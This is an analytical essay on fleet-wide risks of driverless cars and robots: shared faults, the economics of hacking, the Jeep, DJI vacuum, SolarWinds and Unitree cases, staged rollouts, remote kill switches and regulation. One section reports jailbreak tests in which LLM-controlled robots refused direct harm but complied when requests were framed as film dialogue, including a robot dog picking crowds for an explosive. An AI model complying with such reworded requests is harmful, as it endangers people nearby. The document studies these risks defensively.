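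Shared rules can also change how other people behave. Lin imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists and chooses the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. Riders could ignore this rule if one car in a million followed it, but if every car did, they would have a reason to leave their helmets at home, and the rule could lead to more deaths than it prevented. He also expects some drivers to cut in front of driverless cars once they know that the cars will brake or swerve. Designers therefore need to consider how people will respond to a default when they can rely on every car to follow it.

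### Whether owners should choose the settings

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, argues against letting owners adjust how their machines behave, which would be one way to avoid a single rule for everybody, in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018). He starts from an experiment in which his colleague Dieter Vanderelst had one small humanoid robot help another that stood in for a human. The helpful robot calculated how desirable each outcome would be for the "human" and acted to bring about the best one. A small change to this calculation made the robot compete with the other one or act aggressively towards it. Reversing the value's sign was enough to make it aggressive, because it then sought the worst outcome.

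Winfield worries that if the settings were easy to reach, an owner or a technician could change them, by mistake or on purpose. He recommends fixing them in the software so that neither can alter them. This protects against the occasional reckless owner, but it gives the manufacturer sole control. If one owner in 1,000 chooses a dangerous setting, a fleet of 10,000 cars has ten dangerous cars, but if the manufacturer chooses that setting and nobody can alter it, all 10,000 are dangerous.

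The case for adjustable settings rests partly on consent. Lin imagines a car on a cliff road, about to hit a bus carrying 28 children. Driving off the cliff would kill the car's only passenger but probably save many other lives. Lin thinks a person might choose that sacrifice, but he objects to a car choosing it for a passenger who never knew it was possible. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, in *The Ethical Knob* (2017), propose a dial that would let passengers choose between protecting themselves, protecting others and treating everyone equally.

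Gogoll and Müller reply in *Autonomous Cars* (2017) that individual choice could leave everybody worse off. Suppose a selfish setting lowers its owner's risk by one unit but adds two units to the risk of other people. Each owner gains by choosing it whatever the others do, but if everyone chooses it, each person's risk rises by one unit on average. This is a strong objection to settings that shift danger onto other people, and it applies even if every owner understands the choice and makes no mistakes. Consent also does less to justify these settings, because pedestrians never agreed to them. A manufacturer can meet part of Lin's objection by telling passengers the rules in advance.

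Uniform settings also remove the variety that Feldman and his co-authors wanted from mixed fleets. Adjustable settings could restore some of it, but only if people changed them, and judging by Mirai, many would not. The variety would also have to be relevant to the danger. Different preferences about whom to protect in a crash would not have kept traffic moving during the San Francisco blackout.

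A reasonable compromise is to let owners adjust settings for comfort, such as choosing a longer following distance, within safe limits, but not let them change rules that affect other people's safety. Regulators and the public would then need to know those rules, because the manufacturer's choice would affect everyone on the road.

Winfield accepts that fixed settings would not stop a hacker, and he considers hacking the most serious risk. An attacker who changed the ethical rules of an entire fleet could turn its cars into weapons. He thinks explicit ethical rules make this easier because they concentrate control of the machine's behaviour in a small part of its software. He ends the article doubting that driverless cars should have such rules.

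## Why hacking is different from accident

In ordinary use, weather, traffic and luck determine how often a rare trigger occurs. An attacker like the one Winfield fears doesn't have to wait for it, because anyone who knows the trigger and can produce it can decide how often it occurs.

Suppose a fault makes a robot obey any radio message that begins with a certain 12-digit code. If the robot picks up one stray message a minute, each with random digits, it will receive the code by accident about once every 1.9 million years. In a fleet of 4,000 such robots, this would happen about once every 475 years. The fault would probably never appear in the operator's accident records, and millions of hours of testing would not reveal it. But somebody who learned the code could activate all 4,000 robots in one afternoon.

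The rule of three doesn't apply here because it assumes that future use will resemble past use. CrowdStrike broke that assumption by accident when it sent out a rule that needed the 21st input, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for conditions that ordinary use and testing have missed. Warner and colleagues searched for failures in a self-driving truck in much the same way, but with help from its engineers.

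An attacker can also choose when to strike, and could wait for an emergency like the San Francisco blackout, when a stalled car did more harm than usual. An *exploit*, meaning a method of attacking a security weakness, loses much of its value once the company repairs that weakness, so an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible would do best to use it on every unit within reach at once.

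In July 2017, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told US state governors meeting in Rhode Island that a fleet-wide hack was one of the biggest concerns about autonomous vehicles. His example was a prank in which somebody sends every self-driving Tesla to Rhode Island. He wanted people inside a car to have a button that no software could override. Such a button would give passengers some protection, but nobody could press it in an empty robotaxi.

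Lin had pointed out a year earlier that people had hacked, or could hack, just about every computing device ever built, including military systems. He also warned that if police or rental companies could take control of a car remotely, "cyber-carjackers" would have an easy way in. Waymo's cars may well crash less often than human drivers, but crash rates don't reflect the fact that nobody can take over thousands of human drivers at once.

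### When an attack pays

A simple model shows why the size of a fleet matters to an attacker who wants money. Suppose an exploit costs C to develop and brings in g for each unit. If it works on all N units, the attack pays when

g × N > C

If an attack has a fixed cost of C = $1 million and earns g = $100 per unit, the attacker breaks even at 10,000 units. The attacker would lose $900,000 on a fleet of 1,000 and make $9 million on a fleet of 100,000.

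This works because shared software lets the attacker pay the development cost only once. A thief who breaks into cars with a crowbar has to repeat the work for every car, so if one theft costs more than it brings in, robbing more cars only adds to the loss. With the figures above, an attacker with one exploit would make $1 million from 20,000 units that run the same program. If half of them ran an unrelated program, the attacker would need two exploits and would only break even.

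Real prices for security weaknesses are hard to find. DJI, a Chinese drone company that also makes robot vacuums, paid a security researcher $30,000 for a single discovery in 2026, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). An attacker who spent that much to reach 7,000 vacuums would have needed to earn a little over $4 per vacuum to break even. However, the reward reflects what the discovery was worth to DJI, and finding the weakness may have cost much less.

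AI may also be reducing the cost. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, argues that AI coding tools help people with less technical knowledge find and exploit software flaws. If such tools cut C from $1 million to $100,000, the threshold would fall from 10,000 units to 1,000.

The model leaves out the defender, and a company with more units can afford to spend more on security. Suppose it spends $10 per unit, and every dollar adds $5 to the cost of an exploit. C then grows by $50 with each unit, and the threshold doubles to 20,000 units. If the company spends $20 per unit, C grows as fast as the attacker's income and the attack never pays. Security spending probably doesn't work this smoothly, since one overlooked mistake can undo much of the protection it buys.

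Some attackers don't want money. A hostile government might consider $1 million a small price for disrupting a rival's cities, however many units there are. Others are motivated by curiosity, and they may find a weakness that no profit-seeking attacker would have paid to look for.

### Attacking one unit at a time

The number of units an attacker can reach depends on the route. Some attacks break into one unit at a time. Others go through the operator's central servers or update system, and a few can spread directly from one unit to the next.

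In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee. According to SecurityWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Cars Following Jeep Hack*, they could stop the engine and disable the brakes. They demonstrated this on one car, but the weakness was in a radio and navigation system that the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, had put in many models. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1,416,903 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017).

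Fiat Chrysler says in the recall report that an attack required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. But attackers mostly have to meet these requirements once, while developing the attack. The researchers presumably needed a car to study, but they could then attack others without physical access. Even if the work had cost $1 million, that would be only about 70 cents for each vehicle with the weakness.

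The company and its mobile network provider, Sprint, closed the weakness in two steps. On 22 July, the day after a magazine described the hack, Sprint blocked the connection that had made long-range attacks possible. This protected every car from such attacks without any action from its owner. Attackers within about 30 metres could still reach the cars of the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to a mobile hotspot, until a further block on 27 July.

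Repairing the cars' software took much longer. Owners had to install the update from a USB drive the company mailed them, or go to a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that 537,305 vehicles, or 38%, had received the remedy by the first report in October 2015. The figure reached 98.6% in July 2017, two years after the recall. Without Sprint's block, hundreds of thousands of cars would have remained open to long-range attack for months after the attack became public.

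### Attacking through central servers

In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a video game controller. With the help of an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The servers accepted his proof that he owned one vacuum as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 of them, in 24 countries. Lichtenberg reports that Azdoufal could have watched live video from strangers' homes, turned on microphones and compiled floor plans. He told the technology news site The Verge about the problem instead.

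He reached 7,000 vacuums through one mistake in the central system, with almost no extra work after the first. A small vacuum can't do much physical damage, so the danger was mainly to privacy. The same kind of mistake in a robotaxi company's servers could be far more serious, depending on how much control the servers have over the cars. Waymo's remote assistants can advise a car but can't take control of it, which should limit the harm an attacker could do by impersonating one.

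DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* states that the company found the weakness in late January, before two independent researchers reported it, and that some of its power stations had it too. DJI fixed it on its servers, so owners didn't have to do anything. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data.

But the first repair was incomplete because DJI had not applied the patch to all its servers. According to The Verge's account, relayed by DroneXL (2026), a DJI spokesperson had described the problem as fixed shortly before Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still reporting in. Azdoufal had also found at least two other weaknesses. One let people view their own vacuum's camera without the security code, and DJI fixed it by late February. Central repairs can protect everyone quickly, but a missed server can leave thousands of customers exposed without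 their knowledge.

### Attacking through updates

An attacker who controls the update system can install any software on every unit that accepts its updates. The best-known example involves office computers rather than robots. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a program for managing computer networks made by the US company SolarWinds. The updates came from SolarWinds and carried its genuine digital signature, so customers had little reason to distrust them. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed them.

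The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, and said the attackers broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. That is less than 1% of the 18,000 customers they could have reached. Spies have reason to be selective, because each break-in makes discovery more likely. Attackers who wanted to cause damage could have used their access to all 18,000.

Nobody noticed the malicious code for most of the year. A staged rollout might not have helped, because it relies on problems appearing in the first few units, and the code stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. In December, the US cybersecurity agency told federal agencies to disconnect Orion, and SolarWinds issued clean versions. Removing the bad update didn't remove attackers who had already moved into other parts of a network, so each organisation also had to search for them.

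No comparable attack on a fleet of robots seems to be publicly known, but researchers have questioned how some companies send out their updates. River Loop Security's *Security Questions Regarding the Recent DJI Go 4 App* (2021) criticised DJI's drone app because it could update itself while bypassing some of Google's app store controls. In a statement on earlier, similar reports, DJI defended the update function as a safety measure and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. Both sides may be right, since a company needs a fast way to correct unsafe software, but customers depend entirely on the company's own security if nobody else checks its updates.

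### Spreading from robot to robot

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a weakness in the four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and the humanoid G1 and H1, all made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the researchers claimed that an infected robot could find others within radio range and take them over without human help, much as Mirai spread between cameras and routers. One reason is that every unit had the same encryption keys built in, as Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI*.

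The number of robots at risk is uncertain. *39C3*, a heise online report from a hacker conference in Hamburg, gives another research team's figure of more than 50,000 G1s sold. That figure seems high for a humanoid robot and may include other models.

Hackers have since shown that one robot can infect another by short-range radio, in a Shanghai demonstration described in OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*. An epidemic would be much harder to start, because most robots are not close to one another. But in a warehouse where 200 robots work within range of each other, an infection could reach all of them.

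An infected humanoid could also hurt somebody. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes how a security expert took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller, then rushed towards a reporter, swinging its fist.

Unitree has been slow to fix the flaws. Makris and Finisterre contacted the company in May 2025, but it stopped replying in July, and they published their findings in September. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who runs a robot-security company, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth in the meantime and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks.

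Some weaknesses may last as long as the robots do. The researchers in Hamburg had found another in the G1's radio remote control, and Unitree told them it could fix the flaw only in the next generation of hardware. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two more flaws in a version of the G1, neither of which had a confirmed software fix.

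### Robots that follow spoken or written orders

Some robots now use a language model to turn ordinary sentences into actions. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but people can sometimes get around the refusal by rewording the request, known as a *jailbreak*. An attacker may then be able to misuse a robot without breaking into its computer.

In *AI robots can go rogue*, Oxford researcher Barez (2026) describes tests that he and US colleagues ran on several robots. The robots refused direct commands to do things such as hit a person, but they accepted harmful requests presented as film dialogue. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive device. Barez does not report how often the refusals failed.

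*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Science Robotics*, argues that robots need several layers of protection that take account of their surroundings. A refusal that works for a chatbot may not be enough for a robot, because pouring hot water is harmless over a mug but dangerous over somebody's hand. The article cites earlier research for its evidence about jailbreaks, according to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026).

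*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) describes experiments on a self-driving model from NVIDIA, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics and Unitree's Go2 robot dog. It compares five ways of asking for harmful actions, and the most effective one often succeeded in every attempt. The language models in those robots are now at least two years old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current products would fail. In a separate study, Lindahl (2025) reports that every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

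The danger to a fleet depends on whether the same wording works on many robots. Within one product it probably does, because every unit uses the same model and similar instructions. Even if the wording works in only 30% of attempts, an attacker who can send it to 1,000 robots will get about 300 of them to obey.

There is less reason to expect one sentence to work across different products. A harmful plan must also use only commands that the particular robot can carry out. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of these attacks, notes that early attempts often produced no physical action. The more successful methods require a lot of computing and considerable access to the model. But products from different manufacturers may use the same underlying model. The Clearpath robot and the Go2 in the 2024 tests both relied on OpenAI's models, and so does the G1. None of these sources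 reports a test of the same wording across a wide range of robots, so the risk remains uncertain.

An attacker also has to get the words to the robots, and a spoken sentence reaches only those that can hear it, unless the attacker sends it through a central service. But jailbreaks can be combined with other attacks. The researchers in Hamburg used carefully chosen sentences to gain full control of a G1's operating system, which would let an attacker do far more than ask for one harmful action.

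Barez recommends safeguards that work even when the language model is wrong, such as an emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. This is a sensible response to a shared weakness, because a sentence that compromises the model would not also disable the brake. But the brake has to be outside the attacker's reach. In the attack on the Unitree humanoid that Qiao watched, the hackers bypassed the official controller and operated the motors directly, so a safety limit in that controller would have made no difference.

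### The absence of a mass attack

None of these demonstrations injured anyone, and no attacker is publicly known to have used a fleet of robots or driverless cars to attack people. Qiao mentions a worker with a foot injury and a robot that ran into children at a Beijing conference, but doesn't attribute either accident to hacking. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the regulator's review of the Jeep recall, found no crashes, injuries or confirmed hacks.

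This is evidence that mass attacks are harder or less attractive than a demonstration on one machine might suggest. Criminals can usually make more money from theft or ransom than from injuring strangers, and a government that attacked another country's cars would risk retaliation. After taking control, an attacker who wanted to hurt many people would also have to direct thousands of machines in different surroundings before anyone cut them off.

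However, the lack of a mass attack in the 11 years since the Jeep demonstration is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. By the rule of three, it excludes only rates above about one attack every four years, and only if the risk stayed constant. The risk probably changed, because there were few driverless cars or humanoid robots to attack for most of that time.

The records might also miss smaller attacks. NHTSA found 30 reports of theft or strange behaviour in which owners blamed or suspected hacking. Twenty-six came after the magazine article about the Jeep. Most involved equipment such as the radio or air conditioning. The article probably prompted some false alarms, but the timing also suggests that drivers rarely consider hacking until they hear it is possible. They might therefore have mistaken an earlier attack for an ordinary fault.

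In September 2024, Israel detonated explosives hidden in thousands of pagers and radios used by Hezbollah in Lebanon, killing dozens of people and injuring about 3,000. This shows that an attacker with enough resources may prepare for years and then use all the devices at once, without causing earlier injuries that could be counted. It does not show that software alone could do the same, because the explosives did the damage.

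An attack that only made cars stop would be easier than one that made them crash. It could still kill people if the cars delayed ambulances and fire crews, as they did by accident in the San Francisco blackout.

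## Finding and fixing a shared fault

Shared software gives every unit the same fault, but it also makes the fault easier to correct. A human driver who misjudges a flooded road may learn from it, but other drivers will go on making the same mistake. When a robotaxi makes that mistake, engineers can study the recording, change the code and send the new version to every car. In June 2026, Waymo updated its whole fleet of about 4,000 cars in two weeks.

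The argument about rare failures assumes that correction takes time. The best objection is that engineers may remove a shared fault quickly, before it has much chance to do harm.

### Incidents before the repair

Suppose a fault causes λ failures per mile, the fleet drives M miles a day, and the company needs D days after the first failure to find the fault and repair every car. Then:

expected incidents before repair ≈ 1 + λ × M × D

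The 1 is the failure that reveals the fault. Over the next D days, the fleet drives another M × D miles with the fault still in place, so the expected number of further failures is λ × M × D. The average wait for the first failure is 1/(λ × M) days.

The table uses a fault that causes one failure per 10 million miles, cars that each drive 150 miles a day, and a repair that takes 14 days.

| Fleet size | Average wait for first failure | Expected incidents before repair | Incidents per 1,000 cars |
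|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 167 days | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 4,000 | 17 days | 1.8 | 0.46 |
| 40,000 | 1.7 days | 9.4 | 0.24 |

A larger fleet finds the fault sooner but has more incidents while engineers work on the repair. The number of incidents per car still falls, because more cars benefit from the first failure. The objection is therefore strong for faults that cars encounter one at a time. Over ten years, 4,000 cars would have about 219 of these failures without a repair and about two with one.

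Fast repair matters more as the fleet grows. Cutting the repair time from 14 days to one would prevent less than one incident in a fleet of 4,000 but nearly eight in a fleet of 40,000.

The formula assumes that the company recognises the problem at the first failure. If it takes k failures before anyone sees a pattern, the 1 becomes k. For Waymo's construction-zone fault, k was at least six. It also assumes that the repair works, but Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes another 11 times that autumn. If those incidents had the same cause as the 13 in the spring, the fault produced at least 24 incidents, far more than the formula would predict for a fault recognised at the first failure and repaired in two weeks.

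### What a fleet learns from one failure

People often call this process *fleet learning*, although engineers do much of the work. They recover the car's recording, recreate the situation in simulation, change or retrain the software, check that it still handles older cases, and release the update. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* supports the first step by requiring each car to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company to keep that data for three years. The requirement covers only collisions, so a company could comply without keeping any record of a car that drove into a closed lane but hit nothing.

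The lesson also has to apply to the next case, such as a lane closed with a different arrangement of cones. Retraining must not undo earlier learning, which happened in Bloomfield and colleagues' network.

It can be hard to check whether a repair has worked. When Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart in a virtual environment, the timing varied from run to run, so they could not repeat a test exactly. If a car fails such a test before a repair and passes it afterwards, the repair may have worked, or a difference in timing may have kept the fault from appearing. If one repair in five introduced a new fault of the same kind, there would be an average of 1.25 faults to repair for each original one.

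A quick repair does not limit the harm from a trigger that reaches the whole fleet at once. Suppose an update disables the brakes of 4,000 cars at midnight. Every one of those cars on the road at that moment will have an incident, however quickly the engineers respond. CrowdStrike's update caused a failure of this kind. A repair can prevent a recurrence, but only measures taken beforehand can reduce the harm from the first failure.

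### Testing before deployment

In 2008, Lin and colleagues proposed staged testing to find as many faults as possible before a military robot could hurt anyone. Robots would have to pass increasingly difficult tests, and would meet civilians only after a safety inspection. Those that did badly would stay out of service, and the rest would enter it gradually. Lin and colleagues called this "a moral minimum".

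In their chapter on risk, they expect this testing to relieve most of the main concerns and resolve doubts about unpredictable behaviour. They also concede that it will miss some faults. This concession is hard to reconcile with their expectation, and it is the more convincing view.

Their standard for deployment compares a robot's average number of mistakes with a soldier's, which is incomplete for a fleet because it ignores whether the mistakes happen together. A thousand robots could make fewer mistakes in a year than a thousand soldiers and still make them all on the same afternoon. Testing one robot, or several one after another, would not reveal this risk.

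A test site can also mislead the people who use it. Bloomfield and colleagues ran their golf cart on rollers in a small laboratory, facing a panel with a printed picture of a car. The vision software often classified the panel as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. That was mostly a problem with the test, but the laboratory work also revealed a real fault that had not appeared in simulation. After a single braking command, the cart could not speed up again until it had stopped completely, so one false detection could bring it to a halt.

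### Releasing software in stages

Testing will miss some faults, so a company can treat the release as another test. In a *staged rollout*, it sends new software to a few units, watches them, and sends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose 100 cars try an update for a week, each driving 150 miles a day. They cover 105,000 miles. If the update contains a fault that causes one failure per million miles, the chance of seeing it is:

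1 − exp(−105,000 / 1,000,000) ≈ 10%

Nine times out of ten, the company would miss the fault and send it to every car. By the rule of three, the 100 cars would need about 200 days to have a 95% chance of revealing it. A group of 1,000 cars would need only 20 days, but a quarter of a 4,000-car fleet would be running the untested software.

The trial would almost certainly catch an update that fails immediately. Even if the update disabled only one car in 20 on the first day, the chance that none of the 100 cars would fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Staged rollout therefore works best against faulty updates that leave no time for a repair. It is weak against rare faults, but operators can often correct those after the first few failures.

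The first group in a trial has to encounter the same conditions as everyone else. A week in dry Phoenix would not show how self-driving cars handle flooded roads in San Antonio. A fault that depends on a date, or malicious code like that in the SolarWinds updates, can also stay hidden until the trial is over.

When the update is a repair, cars that wait for it can still fail. If the old software causes one failure per million miles, the other 3,900 cars will have about four more failures during the week's trial. For an urgent repair, a company might shorten the trial to a day, or keep the cars with the old software away from the trigger until the trial ends. It should also keep the previous version ready, since Airbus corrected most of its A320s by returning them to older software.

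### Running different software

A company could also run different programs in different cars. If half of a 4,000-car fleet used an unrelated program, a coding mistake in one program could disable at most 2,000 cars.

Using two driving systems means writing and maintaining both. Each system also has its own faults and a smaller fleet to reveal them. Suppose each program contains 100 faults, each of which causes one failure per 10 million miles and takes 14 days to repair. With one program in all 4,000 cars, the formula gives about 184 incidents before engineers have repaired every fault. With two programs in 2,000 cars each, it gives about 284, because there are twice as many first failures. The company would have about 50% more incidents overall in exchange for fewer on its worst day.

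Even that protection is weaker if both programs rely on the same map or mobile network, or fail on the same hard cases, as Knight and Leveson's programs often did. A city might get some of the benefit more cheaply by licensing several robotaxi companies, as long as they don't all buy the same driving software.

Another option is to give each car a simple backup instead of a second full driving program. Zhao and colleagues describe safety subsystems that only have to bring the car to a safe stop. These can be built without machine learning, so engineers can verify them with conventional methods. However, they note that retraining the main software changes which errors the backup has to handle, so a backup that worked well before the update may miss a new kind of mistake.

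The golf cart shows how a backup can share the weakness it is meant to cover. A laser scanner monitored the camera's blind spot and could override the driving software if something came too close. In the laboratory, the scanner sometimes missed objects there or misjudged their distance, so it did not help much in the one place where the cart needed it.

### Keeping units away from the trigger

If a company knows what triggers a fault but can't fix it yet, it can impose an *operating limit*, such as Waymo's restrictions on driving in bad weather. This can stop the incidents much sooner than a repair would.

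Restricting when and where robotaxis drive reduces service. A weather limit removes taxis when people least want to walk, and a freeway limit makes long trips slower. A 20-mile trip takes 20 minutes on a freeway at 60 mph but 48 minutes on city streets at 25 mph, so each car also serves fewer passengers. When a company does not know what triggers a fault, it may have to suspend all service, as Apollo Go did in Wuhan for about four months.

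A limit can also cause crashes if passengers switch to human drivers. The IIHS figures imply about 1.3 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and four for human drivers in the same places. Taking 4,000 robotaxis off the road for a week removes 4.2 million miles of driving. If people drove those miles instead, they would have about 11 more crashes than the robotaxis. A fault that causes one failure per 10 million miles would cause only 0.4 failures in the same week. This comparison overstates the benefit of keeping the robotaxis running, because they drive many of their miles empty and nobody would replace those. A single failure could also be much worse than an ordinary crash. Still, a limit should usually be as narrow as the trigger allows.

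Lin and colleagues discuss a military version of this remedy. Armies could at first use combat robots only in areas of heavy fighting, where they assume civilians have fled, and find the early faults there. That assumption is the plan's weakness, because a civilian who could not leave would face an unproven robot where soldiers also follow looser rules about when to fire.

### Stopping the fleet remotely

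A company that knows neither the fault nor the trigger may want to stop every unit by remote command. Lin and colleagues point out a dilemma in doing this with military robots. Autonomous robots remove a weak point of older weapons, the human operator whom an enemy can attack. A kill switch would create a new one, because an enemy who learned to use it could shut the robots down. Without the switch, however, an army might have no quick way to stop a robot that had gone wrong.

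The authors also worry about an insider threat, in which a rogue officer overrides a robot's controls. They compare this with the problem of guarding nuclear weapons. They think it calls for well-trained officers, sound procedures and technical safeguards, but they do not say what the safeguards should be.

The dilemma is worse for a large fleet. A switch that reaches every car at once is the most useful to the company and also the most attractive to an attacker. The company could divide the switch so that each key stops only 200 cars. An attacker would then need 20 keys to stop 4,000 cars, but the company would also need all 20 in an emergency. Requiring two people to approve each command would make misuse harder and slower, but it would also slow down legitimate use. In Feldman and his co-authors' wildfire story, about 200 cars a minute are lost to the fire, so about 1,000 would be lost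 during a five-minute approval.

The harm from misusing a stop command depends on what it makes the car do. Stopping in a traffic lane can block ambulances, as the San Francisco blackout showed. A command to pull over at the next safe place would take longer to work, but it would give an attacker less to gain. The command should also use code separate from the driving software, so that one fault cannot disable both. Neither measure removes the dilemma, because anyone who can send a convincing command can still stop the car.

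### What the rules require

The main international rules are UN Regulations 155 and 156, which the European Union, Japan and many other countries use when approving new vehicle types. The EU has applied both to new types since July 2022 and to nearly all new vehicles since July 2024.

Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires a manufacturer to assess the threats to its vehicles, including attacks through its own servers, and to keep watching for attacks after it sells them. It must report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. Regulation 156, on software updates, requires the manufacturer to protect updates from tampering, check that each one is compatible with the vehicles that will receive it, and work out whether it changes anything the authority approved. If a remote update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter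 a safe state.

That last requirement would not have prevented a failure like CrowdStrike's, because the faulty file arrived intact and caused damage afterwards. Neither regulation requires a staged rollout, so a manufacturer could comply with both and still send a bad update to every car in one night.

The United States has not joined the agreement behind these regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the main federal duty specific to automated driving is to report crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the current reporting order, which applies only to companies the agency has named. A company has five days to report a crash involving an automated vehicle if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. Less serious crashes that meet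 certain conditions go into a monthly report.

The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. It therefore would not cover a car that drives into a closed lane and leaves without touching anything, even though such incidents may be the earliest sign of a shared fault. NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order as it was, partly because reports on near misses would add to companies' work. It estimates that reporting now takes the companies a combined 19,208 hours a year, about the work of ten full-time employees. Reporting every near miss could take far longer, but a short monthly count of the most serious kinds would probably be manageable. Companies must still report a safety defect once they have identified one, even without a crash. NHTSA said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation.

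California goes further in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* lists the provisions on emergency response as in force from 1 July. The rules may not last in their present form. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the Teamsters union has promised a legal challenge and that some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

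In California, a company must test ordinary driverless cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before deploying them (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). It must also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the cars are safe. As in the staged-rollout example, which covered a similar distance, 100,000 miles of testing has only about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that causes one failure per million miles. Even if no failures occurred, the testing would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 33,000 miles. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the safety case, and Covington notes that the rules do not define the "unreasonable risk" that the DMV must rule out.

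A company needs a new application, with a further 25,000 test miles for an ordinary car, to add a type of road, raise the top speed by more than 15 mph or remove a restriction listed on its permit. Software updates are not on the list of changes that require an application, so a company can replace the software in every car without new test miles, as long as the cars keep to the same roads, speeds and hours. This lets the company repair faults quickly, but the company could also introduce a new fault across the fleet without any outside check.

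The rules on emergencies address several problems from the San Francisco blackout. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, whereas the city's dispatchers spent an average of five minutes on each call to Waymo that day. Remote staff must be able to immobilise a car, let an emergency worker move it, or make it move as directed. Emergency officials can also send a message that closes an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay away. In the wildfire story, about 400 more cars would have been lost during those two minutes, but an order to avoid the ridge would have saved the rest.

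That message is a new way to control a whole fleet from outside, so Lin and colleagues' dilemma applies to it. Someone impersonating an official could clear a district of robotaxis or send them all into the surrounding streets. The California DMV rules require companies to certify that their cars meet current industry standards for resisting intrusions and false commands, so the strength of the protection depends on those standards.

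California also collects some information that the federal order leaves out. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has to pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Companies must also report immobilised cars and total mileage every quarter. When the DMV investigates an incident, it can ask which software version was involved, which would help it tell whether several incidents had the same cause.

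If the DMV finds a danger, it can reduce the number of cars a company operates or limit where, when and in what weather they drive. The freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026 was one such restriction. The DMV can also immediately suspend the permit for any cars under an open federal recall of their driving system. Because software recalls often cover every car, a suspension could shut down a company's entire service in the state. This power also gives companies a reason to finish an update before they announce a recall, although federal law allows them only five working days to report a defect after determining that it exists.

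## Whether one large accident is worse than many small ones

Suppose two robotaxi fleets each cause an average of ten deaths a year. The *scattered fleet* has about ten fatal crashes a year, each killing one person. The *clustered fleet* usually has none, but every year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a shared fault will kill 10,000 people at once. If each fleet operates among 10 million people, each person has a one-in-a-million chance of dying this way each year, whichever fleet they live with.

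| | Scattered fleet | Clustered fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per year | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | About 3 | About 316 |
| Chance of a year without deaths | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| Worst year in 80 | About 18 deaths | Probably none, but an 8% chance of 10,000 |

The fleets cause the same total harm on average, so any moral difference between them has to come from the timing.

### Counting each life equally

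The case for treating the fleets alike is that a death is just as bad for the person who dies, whether or not thousands of others die on the same day. A regulator who gives extra weight to large accidents may also save fewer people. If the same money could repair either the clustered fleet or two scattered fleets, repairing the clustered fleet would save an average of ten fewer lives a year.

Some people might even prefer the clustered fleet, because it would have a 92% chance of killing nobody in 80 years, while the scattered fleet would kill about 800 people.

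Fear of large accidents can also cause deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some people drove instead of flying. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (Gigerenzer, 2004) estimates that in the following three months this led to more deaths on US roads than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked flights. A regulator who shared the public's dread of a robotaxi disaster could make a similar mistake by keeping people in more dangerous human-driven cars.

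### What a large accident adds

A large accident can overwhelm hospitals, so that more of the injured die. Suppose one in 20 badly injured people dies with prompt treatment and one in five without it. If 10,000 people are badly injured in separate crashes and all get prompt treatment, about 500 die. If they are all injured in one afternoon, and the hospitals can treat only 1,000 of them promptly, about 1,850 die.

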